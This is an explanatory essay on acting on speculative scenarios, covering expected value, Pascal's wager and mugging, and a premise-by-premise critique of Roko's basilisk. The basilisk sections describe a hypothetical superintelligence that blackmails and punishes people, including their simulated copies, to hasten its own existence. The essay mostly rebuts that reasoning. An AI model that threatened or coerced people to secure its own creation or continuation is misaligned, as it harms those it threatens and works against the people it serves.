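# Objections to letting speculative scenarios about future agents drive present decisions

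## What makes a scenario relevant to a decision

A speculative scenario describes a future for which there is little or no direct evidence, and no early feedback on whether acting on it works. Some people argue that such scenarios should shape what we do today because so much would be at stake if they came true. These include human extinction, vast populations living millions of years from now, and powerful agents that do not exist yet. An extreme case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future superintelligent AI would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Philosophers and statisticians have objected to basing decisions on such scenarios. Their objections would show quite different things if they succeeded, and telling them apart takes a little decision theory.

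### Probability, value and expected value

Probability here means degree of belief, or how confident a person is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Decision theorists often interpret it this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though the same mathematics works for objective chances.

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a positive result raises the probability of illness from 0.1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. The probability stays low, even though the test is fairly good, because the prior is so low. There is usually no test at all for a speculative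 scenario, so the probability a person gives it depends almost entirely on the prior.

The expected value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome, if one does the act) × V(outcome)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. But if the values are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes rank in the same order, yet leaving the umbrella has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4. So anyone who argues from expected value needs to know how much better one outcome is than another,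 which is hard to know about the far future.

Value and utility can differ. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) points out that utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out, so that each extra life saved adds less utility than the one before. In the examples below, value means the number of lives saved, so every life counts equally.

### Three factors

A scenario is decision-relevant if it can change which option is best. Whether it can depends on how probable the scenario is, how much is at stake, and how far one's act changes the probability of the outcome. If the act makes no difference outside the scenario, its contribution is a product:

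gain = P(scenario) × value at stake × change in the outcome's probability, if the scenario is true

People tend to argue about how likely a scenario is and how much is at stake, and forget to ask whether their choice would affect the outcome. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a burst of radiation from a dying star will kill all eight billion people on Earth this century, and no one can do anything to provide warning or protection. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, but it is the same for every option, so it doesn't change how the options rank. The burst would become relevant if someone thought of a shelter that might work.

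MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, use a similar product to assess historical events and choices that affect the long run. They multiply the average value per year of some feature of the world by how long it lasts and by its contingency, which is the share of that time due to the event. If a law stands for 100 years but would have stood for 90 of them anyway, its contingency is 0.1. If it would have stood for all 100, its contingency and the product are both zero, however good the law is. A variant adds a fourth factor, the probability that the feature is present at all.

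A positive product is still not enough, because the gain has to beat whatever the same time or money would do elsewhere.

Decision theorists also disagree about what it means for an act to "change" a probability. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put either $1 million or nothing in a closed box, and offers a person that box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The million is there only if she predicted that the person would take the closed box alone. Suppose she is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose. Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the act, so they favor taking only the closed box, which has an expected payoff of $900,000, over taking both, which has an expected payoff of $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes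 always yields $1,000 more.

The two theories normally imply the same decisions about asteroids and epidemics. They can imply different decisions about an acausal threat, one that would work only because its target predicts it, with no signal passing from the threatener to the target. The basilisk's threat is acausal, so a person's view of Newcomb's problem can affect whether she thinks the third factor is zero.

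### A sure rescue against a long shot

Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, or give the same money to a project with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁸ lives. That chance combines two factors, such as a one-in-a-million chance that the scenario is true and a one-in-a-billion chance that the project changes the outcome if it is. Multiplying the combined chance by the lives at stake gives 1,000 expected lives saved, compared with one for the certain rescue.

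| Chance that the project saves 10¹⁸ lives | Expected lives saved | Better option by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | the project |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | a tie |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.1 | the sure rescue |

If the project's probability of success is 10⁻¹⁹, the sure rescue has ten times its expected value. The recommendation therefore depends entirely on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can tell apart. At either probability, the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. A track record would not help, because even at the higher probability only about one such project in a million billion would succeed.

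In Wilkinson's own, starker example, a donor has $2,000, enough to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and it has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson settles the third factor by stipulating that the research would succeed with the donation and only with it, whereas real donors have to estimate that factor.

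How bad are estimates at this scale? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to distrust them. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the chance of both is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The true flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of their papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

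The same formula applies to the donor, though Ord and colleagues do not discuss such a case. If an argument puts the project's chance of success at 10⁻¹⁹, there may still be one chance in a thousand that the argument is wrong. To be sure that the overall chance is below the break-even point of 10⁻¹⁸, the donor would need to know that the chance of success if the argument is wrong is under about 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody knows that.

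When an estimate is extremely low, almost any error in it means the true figure is higher, which seems to favour the long shot over the sceptic. But Ord and colleagues are writing about the probability of an event, which cannot fall below zero. The difference a project makes can be negative, because the project may do harm if the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

Intuition is a poor substitute for calculation here. In research that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. Wilkinson uses findings like this to discredit the intuition that long shots are absurd. They are equally a reason to doubt anyone who feels sure that 10⁻¹⁵ is about right.

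*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, considers the objection that worrying about AI amounts to Pascal's mugging, in which someone with no evidence promises or threatens something so vast that expected value seems to require paying. The paper sets the objection aside because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That seems right as far as it goes, since the problem is specific to tiny probabilities. A risk that experts put at 5 per cent may really be 2 or 10 per cent, but the case for acting on it will often hold at either figure. The paper's comparison is with *Challenger*, the space shuttle lost in 1986, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. In many decisions where doing nothing is itself one of the options, rough, contested expert judgements are all anyone has.

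### Pascal's wager and Goodhart's law

Arguments from vast stakes go back to the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes his argument as one for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the modern version. If God exists, wagering for God brings infinite value, while every other outcome has finite value. Rationality requires giving God's existence some positive probability and maximizing expected utility. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so one should wager for God unless the probability is exactly zero. However, letting a million-ticket lottery decide whether to wager also has infinite expected utility, so the premises do not single out wagering. The argument can also be made with a finite reward. Hájek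 and Jackson observe that the Wager's audience is finite, so there is a lowest probability among those who give God's existence a positive one, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh even that. The 10¹⁸ lives in the donor's choice serve as this kind of reward.

The other idea comes from economics. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law now refers to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. School test scores, for example, are a decent guide to what pupils have learned as long as little depends on them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores, some teachers will drill test technique and a few may alter the marks, and scores will go up without any more learning.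 *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and distinguishes four ways this happens. The paper does not discuss speculative scenarios, but the idea extends naturally to them. An estimate of expected value is a proxy for actual value, and choosing whichever option has the highest estimate puts pressure on that proxy. A claim about enormous stakes is also a kind of signal, and it may become less reliable once people benefit from making such claims.

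### Four kinds of objection

Suppose the donor picks the sure rescue. She might have any of four quite different reasons.

She may think the decision rule is wrong. She can then accept the 10⁻¹⁵ and the 10¹⁸ and agree that their product is 1,000, but deny that she ought to choose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rivals to expected utility, lists four major challenges to the orthodox theory: infinite or unbounded value, risk-aversion, imprecise probabilities, and goods that cannot be compared on one scale.

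Or she may accept the rule but think the estimate is wrong. Perhaps the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ came from the project's own staff, or she noticed the project only because its estimate was the highest of hundreds. If she corrects the estimate and multiplies again, the sure rescue may have the higher expected value.

Third, she may be thinking about who will ask her for money next. If a story about 10¹⁸ lives gets people to give money, more people will tell such stories, whether or not they are true. This objection is to a policy of acting on such claims, so it can hold even if the present project is honest.

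Finally, she may believe that acting on the scenario demands too much in practice. Someone who takes every such scenario seriously gives up money, attention and peace of mind, and may neglect people she could certainly have helped.

Showing that a scenario's estimates are unreliable does not show that the rule for acting on them is wrong, or vice versa. Both kinds of objection have been raised against strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's choices. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case made by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill lists them separately. One objection is to the estimates, on the grounds that we are clueless about the far-future effects of what we do. The other is that it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would help many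 people almost for certain. This is an objection to the rule, and it applies even if the estimate is right. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that none of the five versions of cluelessness they examine undermines their argument, but they regard fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to it.

Likewise, a critic who persuades the donor that her probability should have been 10⁻¹⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁵ has used expected value to change her mind and has given her no reason to abandon it. If the critic shows that rewarding frightening stories attracts liars, she has good reason to be wary of strangers with stories, but this has no bearing on the odds of an asteroid strike.

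## Roko's basilisk, premise by premise

The harm in Roko's basilisk comes from an agent that chooses to inflict it because of what people do now, whereas the outcome of the donor's long shot depends on luck. Critics can therefore question whether the agent would have any reason to carry out the punishment, as well as how likely it is to exist.

### What Roko posted

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. He was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The "burden" in the title was the problem of giving everything one could to this cause without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones.

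Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had proposed a superintelligent AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an idealized version of what people want that leaves room for moral progress. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed but hostile article, explains that such an AI might care how soon it was created, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them. Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that it would commit to punishing people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this would make donors give more, so the AI would arrive sooner. People who had never thought about the problem would be safe, while those who had thought about the threat itself would be in the most danger, since they had the best chance of simulating the AI's reasoning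 in their heads.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI like this. According to LessWrong's article on the basilisk, his argument was against any powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian optimizing for humanity's extrapolated values. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm Yudkowsky's research institute rather than raise money for it. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the AI to have a different goal that would not let it threaten people who were reducing existential risk.

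Many later accounts get this backwards and say Roko was recruiting helpers for the AI. *Business Insider*, for example, took the moral to be that people had better help the robots. The LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* traces the mistake to a confusion about conditionals. "If we build this AI, it will torture people who didn't help" can support two opposite conclusions. Someone who assumes the AI is coming may decide to help, while someone who finds the torture unacceptable may conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build it. The post adds that the websites describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it that way.

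Still, Roko suggested that worried donors could satisfy the AI by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so the ticket would win in some branch. He thought this would fulfil their side of the bargain. When someone asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure". So he opposed building the AI but also took precautions in case somebody built it anyway.

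### Cooperating with a copy of oneself

Roko's argument relies on an unorthodox view of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without being able to make a binding agreement. With the payoffs that LessWrong uses, a player receives:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $10 | $0 |
| **She defects** | $15 | $1 |

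Suppose the other player is an exact copy of her. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, and her move doesn't cause the copy's move, so she treats the copy's move as fixed, though unknown. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 15p + (1 − p), or 1 + 14p. Defecting is better by 1 + 4p, whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1 each. Yet she knew from the start that they would make the same move, so the only possible results were $10 each and $1 each.

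Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to deal with such cases. An agent who uses it asks what would follow if the calculation she is performing came out as "cooperate". Her copy is performing the same calculation, so it would cooperate too. She therefore compares the $10 she gets if both cooperate with the $1 she gets if neither does, and cooperates. Two agents who are not copies can also do this if both use the theory and both know that they do. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. She follows it even if some other act would serve her better once she has made a particular observation. Neither theory has a complete formal statement.

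The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy, either. Oesterheld writes that some decision theorists think one should cooperate with any sufficiently similar opponent, an idea that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. The payoffs determine how similar the opponent must be. Let q be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as she does, whichever move that is. If she treats her own choice as evidence about the opponent's, cooperating is worth 10q and defecting is worth q + 15(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 0.625. An opponent who tosses a coin matches her only half the time, so she should defect against him.

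None of this requires the players to be alive at the same time, because what links their choices is the similarity of their reasoning.

### Alice and Bob

The same link seems to make blackmail across time possible. In LessWrong's example explaining Roko's idea, Alice lives before Bob, an algorithm that will produce things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. She therefore knows what he will do, which seems to force her to leave him the money even though he cannot send her a message.

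Whether Bob's threat is real depends on his decision theory, and Alice can tell from his code whether he would carry it out. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and punishing Alice would leave him 1 worse off. If he uses causal decision theory, he won't punish her, because she has already made her choice and punishing her would gain him nothing. If he uses updateless decision theory, he compares policies. The policy "punish unless paid" is worth 10 if Alice reads it and pays, while "never punish" is worth nothing, so he may be the sort of agent who punishes.

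The blackmailed person could still refuse. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a later theory of the same family, blackmailers leave an agent alone if they know it will not give in. LessWrong notes that nobody has formally shown that an agent following any of these theories would give in to blackmail. So even in the case most favorable to the blackmailer, it is unclear whether the blackmail would succeed.

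### The argument in six premises

Roko cast the future AI as Bob and present-day donors as Alice. He did not set the argument out in steps, but to give anyone a reason to obey the AI it needs at least these premises:

1. A superintelligent AI of the relevant kind will exist.
2. It will gain from people in the past having acted out of fear of it.
3. It will carry out the punishment on those who did not help.
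4. The people it threatens can model it well enough for the threat to bind them, as Alice can model Bob.
5. The punishment will fall on someone they care about.
6. Allowing for its probability, the loss they face is greater than the cost of complying.

RationalWiki objects that a long chain of conditions is improbable, however convincing the story sounds. That is true, but it doesn't refute the argument. If each of the first five premises had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 1 in 32, which is too high to ignore when the outcome is torture. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether particular premises are much less likely than even.

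### The AI and its motive

Roko's post requires an AI that wants what is best for humanity but is ruthless enough to torture its own supporters. Yudkowsky put the probability that a "Friendly" AI, one that preserves human values, would do this at about zero. Torture and blackmail are contrary to the values such an AI would carry out. He said that if he had expected some design to behave this way, he would have built a different AI.

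Defenders can reply that the AI need not be benevolent, since any superintelligence with a strong interest in its own existence might make the same threat. This makes the first premise easier to accept but weakens the second. An AI indifferent to human deaths gains nothing from the 150,000 lives saved for each day it arrives earlier. Nor can an AI that already exists make its own existence more likely in the ordinary sense. It would have to care about something more exotic, such as the share of all possible worlds that contain it.

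If the AI is the benevolent one, frightening people could achieve a lot even if each of them had very little influence. At 150,000 deaths a day, bringing the AI forward by one minute would save up to about 100 lives. The science fiction writer Charles Stross has pointed out that this influence would be indirect if the AI developed by repeatedly improving a simpler program. He said that holding today's humans responsible for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee Hitler. This objection is mainly about fairness. Roko had already granted that the punishment would be unjust, and a utilitarian AI would care only about whether the threat worked.

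Gerard's point about a mob is the better objection to the second premise. The threat might well not work, because frightened people might try to stop the AI instead of funding it. Roko himself responded to the threat by arguing for a different design. If fear delays the AI on balance, an AI that wants to arrive early has a reason to be known as harmless.

### Following through

In a 2014 Reddit thread, Yudkowsky set out what he called the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help. Punishing them uses resources and gains the AI nothing, since the future cannot cause the past. If the AI uses causal decision theory, the third premise is false.

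Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter, because his own work challenged causal decision theory. If agents can have good reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they might also have good reason to carry out a threat after it has succeeded or failed. The first objection therefore depends on which decision theory the AI would use, which nobody knows.

An AI that began with causal decision theory probably wouldn't rewrite itself into the kind of agent that punishes, so the basilisk would need a different decision theory from the beginning. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) examines a related problem in which blackmailers choose targets by predicting how an agent's original source code would behave. An agent using causal decision theory sees no point in rewriting itself to resist them, since the rewrite cannot change a prediction based on its old code. The paper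 doesn't apply this to the basilisk, but similar reasoning seems to hold. A causal reasoner might commit itself to carrying out threats against people who will observe the commitment, but it would see no benefit in committing to punish people who had already made their choices.

Yudkowsky's second point applies even if the AI has one. The AI would prefer to have people believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. This is like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma after persuading the other player to cooperate.

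A little algebra, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how much this matters. Let G be the AI's gain if a person complies, and C the cost of punishing her if she doesn't. Let p be the probability that she complies if the AI is one that would really punish her, and r the probability that she complies if it is one that would not. Being a real punisher is worth pG − (1 − p)C, and being a harmless AI that people happen to fear is worth rG. Punishing is the better policy only if

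(p − r) × G > (1 − p) × C

If people fear both kinds of AI equally, then p equals r and the left side is zero, so any C above zero is a reason not to punish. Suppose G is a million, C is 1, and one person in a hundred complies in either case. The harmless AI gets 10,000 per person threatened, while the punisher gets 9,999.01.

The best reply is that G could be enormous. With the same figures, the punisher comes out ahead if p exceeds r by just one in a million. So the objection works only if people's beliefs have practically no connection to what the AI would really do, rather than just being a poor guide to it. Whether that is so depends on the fourth premise.

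### What a human would have to know

Alice has Bob's source code, so her belief that he will punish her depends on whether he actually would. If his code were different, she would read something different. People who fear the basilisk have read a description of it on the internet, and that description is the same whatever kind of AI people eventually build. Their fear is not evidence about the AI's actual policy, so p and r are equal as far as anyone can tell.

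Yudkowsky's third point is the strongest of the three. In 2014 he believed that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even if they tried. Two AIs that knew each other in great detail and badly wanted to cooperate might manage to rule out cheating. A human lacks that knowledge and has no motive to acquire it, since its only effect would be to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

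The threat works only if people can predict what the AI will do. If they can't, the AI's intelligence cannot make up for it, even if the AI can predict people perfectly.

One possible reply appeals to superrationality, which requires only that the agents be sufficiently similar. A person who expects a stranger to reason as she does has some grounds for it, because they have similar brains and she has met many other people. But she has no comparable evidence about a superintelligence that may use a decision theory nobody has yet worked out. A comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people frightened by ideas of this kind, adds that understanding a decision theory is different from implementing it. Reading about timeless decision theory doesn't make someone an agent whose choices follow from it.

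Yudkowsky said that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around them. Readers can't give much weight to arguments they haven't seen, but the published arguments don't depend on them.

### Who suffers, and what complying costs

In some versions of the basilisk, the AI punishes a simulated copy of a person who died long before. RationalWiki objects that the AI couldn't make an accurate copy, because most of the information it needed would be gone. It adds that many people wouldn't regard the copy's suffering as their own, and claims that the whole premise becomes meaningless for anyone who denies that a copy of her is her.

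This goes too far. The AI might arrive while the people it wants to punish are still alive, and then it would not need copies. Someone who thinks of the copy as a stranger may still be horrified that it will be tortured because of her. A defender can also reply that this person may already be a simulation, an idea that the researcher Stuart Armstrong had discussed on LessWrong a few months before Roko's post, though Roko didn't use it. A critic can reasonably doubt the fifth premise but shouldn't rely on that doubt to defeat the argument.

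The sixth premise compares the loss of all one's disposable income, which full compliance requires, with the harm of the punishment multiplied by how much complying reduces its probability. A few months after his post, Roko described the probability as "not a very small one", and more like 1 in 500. If complying removed a 1 in 500 risk entirely, it would be worthwhile as long as the punishment was more than 500 times as bad as losing the income. Prolonged torture could easily be that bad. If the probability were 10⁻¹⁵, the punishment would have to be more than a million billion times as bad, so complying would be worthwhile only in a scenario involving almost unimaginable suffering.

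Both calculations assume that complying reduces the risk. Complying might increase it if the AI punishes only those who take its threats seriously, or if a different AI would punish people for helping this one. Roko saw part of the problem himself. He wrote that if donors gave more to escape punishment, the AI would be even more likely to want to punish them.

### A defence of the argument

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* states the usual view on LessWrong, that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans". More recently, one user of the site has argued that this confidence is premature. The user's argument replaces Roko's benevolent AI with any superintelligence that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. It concludes that a rational person who has already thought deeply about the threat would try to speed up AI development. Journalists had wrongly attributed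 that conclusion to Roko.

Its most interesting claim concerns the fourth premise. The user argues that a human does not need to model a whole superintelligence, because most of that mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people. The only relevant part is a short piece of reasoning that threats make people help, so an agent benefits from being the kind that carries them out. A human can follow that reasoning as well as an AI can. If both use it, they are related in the same way as two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma.

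But a human can follow an argument for a policy without knowing that an agent will adopt it. The AI can consider the same short argument and then weigh other facts, such as its targets' inability to check what it does. Similarly, a chess player may correctly see why a grandmaster would want to capture a rook, but miss something two moves later that makes the capture a mistake. To know that the AI's reasoning stops where hers does, the human would need to know about the rest of its mind, which the defence says she can ignore.

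The user considers a version of this problem in which the AI might simulate the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then disregard the result. The reply is that, in timeless decision theories, if the AI can logically discard the reasoning, the human was mistaken to think it sound. That is correct, but it amounts to accepting the critic's objection, which was that the human is mistaken.

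Defenders also point out that the idea still disturbs some people, even when they know the counterarguments. An AI could exploit this fear without punishing anyone, because these people are already afraid, before any such AI exists and regardless of what it would do. In the notation used above, their fear raises p and r equally.

Another part of the defence is that the AI could punish people in only a few randomly selected worlds, which would lower C, the average loss from punishing. This would help if p were slightly greater than r, but if they are equal, even a very small loss is a reason not to punish.

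The user's remaining argument appeals to disagreement. LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but give different reasons, and the user infers that the question is still open. Disagreement about reasons would be worrying if each critic thought the others' objections were wrong. But an argument with six premises can fail in several places. Someone who rejects the first premise and someone who rejects the fourth may both be right, and their objections together weaken the argument more than either does alone.

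Finally, the user puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies the threat, because the torture would be so terrible, and suggests that even a 0.1 per cent chance of it should not reassure anybody. That would be a fair point if the probability were 0.1 per cent, but the user gives no reason for that figure, and the severity of a punishment is not evidence that anyone will inflict it.

### The stakes and the strategy

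The basilisk combines two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is the Pascalian argument that, however improbable the AI is, the torture would be so bad that a person ought to comply. If she finds the probability too low to worry about, the storyteller can always make the torture worse. This argument would have the same form if the danger were an asteroid. It depends on maximizing expected value even at tiny probabilities, and on the claim that complying reduces the danger.

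The other argument is strategic and does not apply to the asteroid, which will hit the Earth or miss it whether or not people are afraid. The AI has a reason to punish people only if its disposition to do so changes what they do, so the danger depends on how they respond to the threat. A policy of refusing threats can therefore make sense against a blackmailer, though it would be pointless against an asteroid.

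Yudkowsky's main objections are to the strategic argument, and they would hold even if the AI were certain to exist. Suppose someone knows for certain that a superintelligence will be built in 2060 and will wish it had been built sooner. If it uses causal decision theory, it gains nothing by punishing her. If it uses some other theory, it would still rather be feared without spending resources on punishment, and she can't tell whether it would punish her. Making the threatened torture a thousand times worse doesn't make the threat more credible, because it gives the AI no better reason to carry it out.

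A determined Pascalian can answer that these objections may be mistaken. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies to refutations too, and perhaps there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning about incentives contains an error. Such an error would not prove that the AI punishes people or that complying would protect them. But the Pascalian needs only some positive probability that both are true, and can then describe a punishment large enough to make up for how small that probability is. Yudkowsky's reply does not rule this out. The same answer can be given to the refutation of any threat, including one from a stranger who claims to have magical powers, because nobody can be completely certain that a refutation is sound.

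## How unbounded values let tiny probabilities decide

The stranger with magical powers comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), published three years before Roko's. He demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and the mugger uses four of them. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

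Yudkowsky assumed a prior based on Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Each hypothesis is expressed as a computer program, and if the shortest such program is K bits long, the hypothesis has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the prior. Because the prior depends only on length, a hypothesis with a short program gets a relatively high prior even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe and use more memory than the universe could hold.

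The hypothesis that a stranger has magical powers is complicated, because the program has to describe a world outside ours and a man in contact with it, so its prior is extremely low. But the number of victims adds hardly anything to the program's length. If each character takes eight bits, one more arrow divides the prior by 256, while the number of victims grows by a facttoo large to express in ordinary notation. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

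He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars, but he couldn't say which step of the argument was wrong. He worried about an AI designed to reason this way. A person would dismiss the mugger, but the AI would have no separate common sense to check its answer against, so the mugger's claim might override every other consideration. Rival gods had seemed to defeat Pascal's original wager because their infinite rewards are all the same size and may cancel out, but finite stakes like the mugger's cancel only if their probabilities match exactly.

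### The mugger's promise

In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger says that 2,000 times the contents should then be a bargain. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

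This is a good answer, because if Pascal's probability falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, no promise is worth accepting. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger changes the question instead of objecting to this reasoning. The mugger claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can deliver any finite amount of happiness, and Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

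Pascal has named a probability before hearing the offer. He values happy days in proportion to their number and treats his 10 livres as worth one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, for a net gain of 99. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics. He wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal gives him the wallet.

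Pascal could have refused to name one probability for every promise and instead let it keep falling as the offer grew, as he did with the 20,000 livres. To be safe from offers of any size, he would need to keep his probability of receiving N days below 1/N. A prior based on description length cannot do this, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. This response is therefore available in Bostrom's version but not in Yudkowsky's, unless Pascal adopts a different prior.

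The mugger's argument doesn't need magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), set in a modern pub, a mugger who wants a pint argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### Adding up every hypothesis

Both muggers assume that expected value gives an answer, and that the answer is to pay. Those assumptions depend on considering only one outlandish hypothesis. Suppose a person considers an endless list of them, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and values of 4, −16, 64, −256 and so on. The first four contributions to expected value are 2, −4, 8 and −16, which give running totals of 2, −2, 6 and −10. The totals swing more widely with each hypothesis and never settle, so there is no expected value.

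Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed a variant of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that this is bound to happen under fairly general conditions. In the setting of de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment, which returns whole numbers. The agent has tried only finitely many inputs. The proof requires that:

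- the agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen so far
- each of these has a positive probability, no lower than a limit that a computer could calculate from the function's position in a list of programs
- the agent's utility depends on the output and is unbounded, with a size at least as great as some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

Under these conditions, no untried input has an expected utility.

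The proof goes through the list of programs in order and records the largest output that any program so far gives for the input in question. This record exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and yields at least as much utility (or disutility) as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot shrink faster than a computable function allows, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge. Since the sum always converges when utility is bounded, a computable utility function has expected utilities in this setting if and only if it is bounded.

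*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If a computer can find sequences with arbitrarily high utility, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the computer can also find sequences with arbitrarily low utility.

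This undermines the mugger's case as well as the victim's confidence. If Pascal's utility and prior met these conditions, neither handing over the wallet nor keeping it would have a defined expected utility. The mugger gets his surplus of 99 days only by counting no hypotheses beyond his own.

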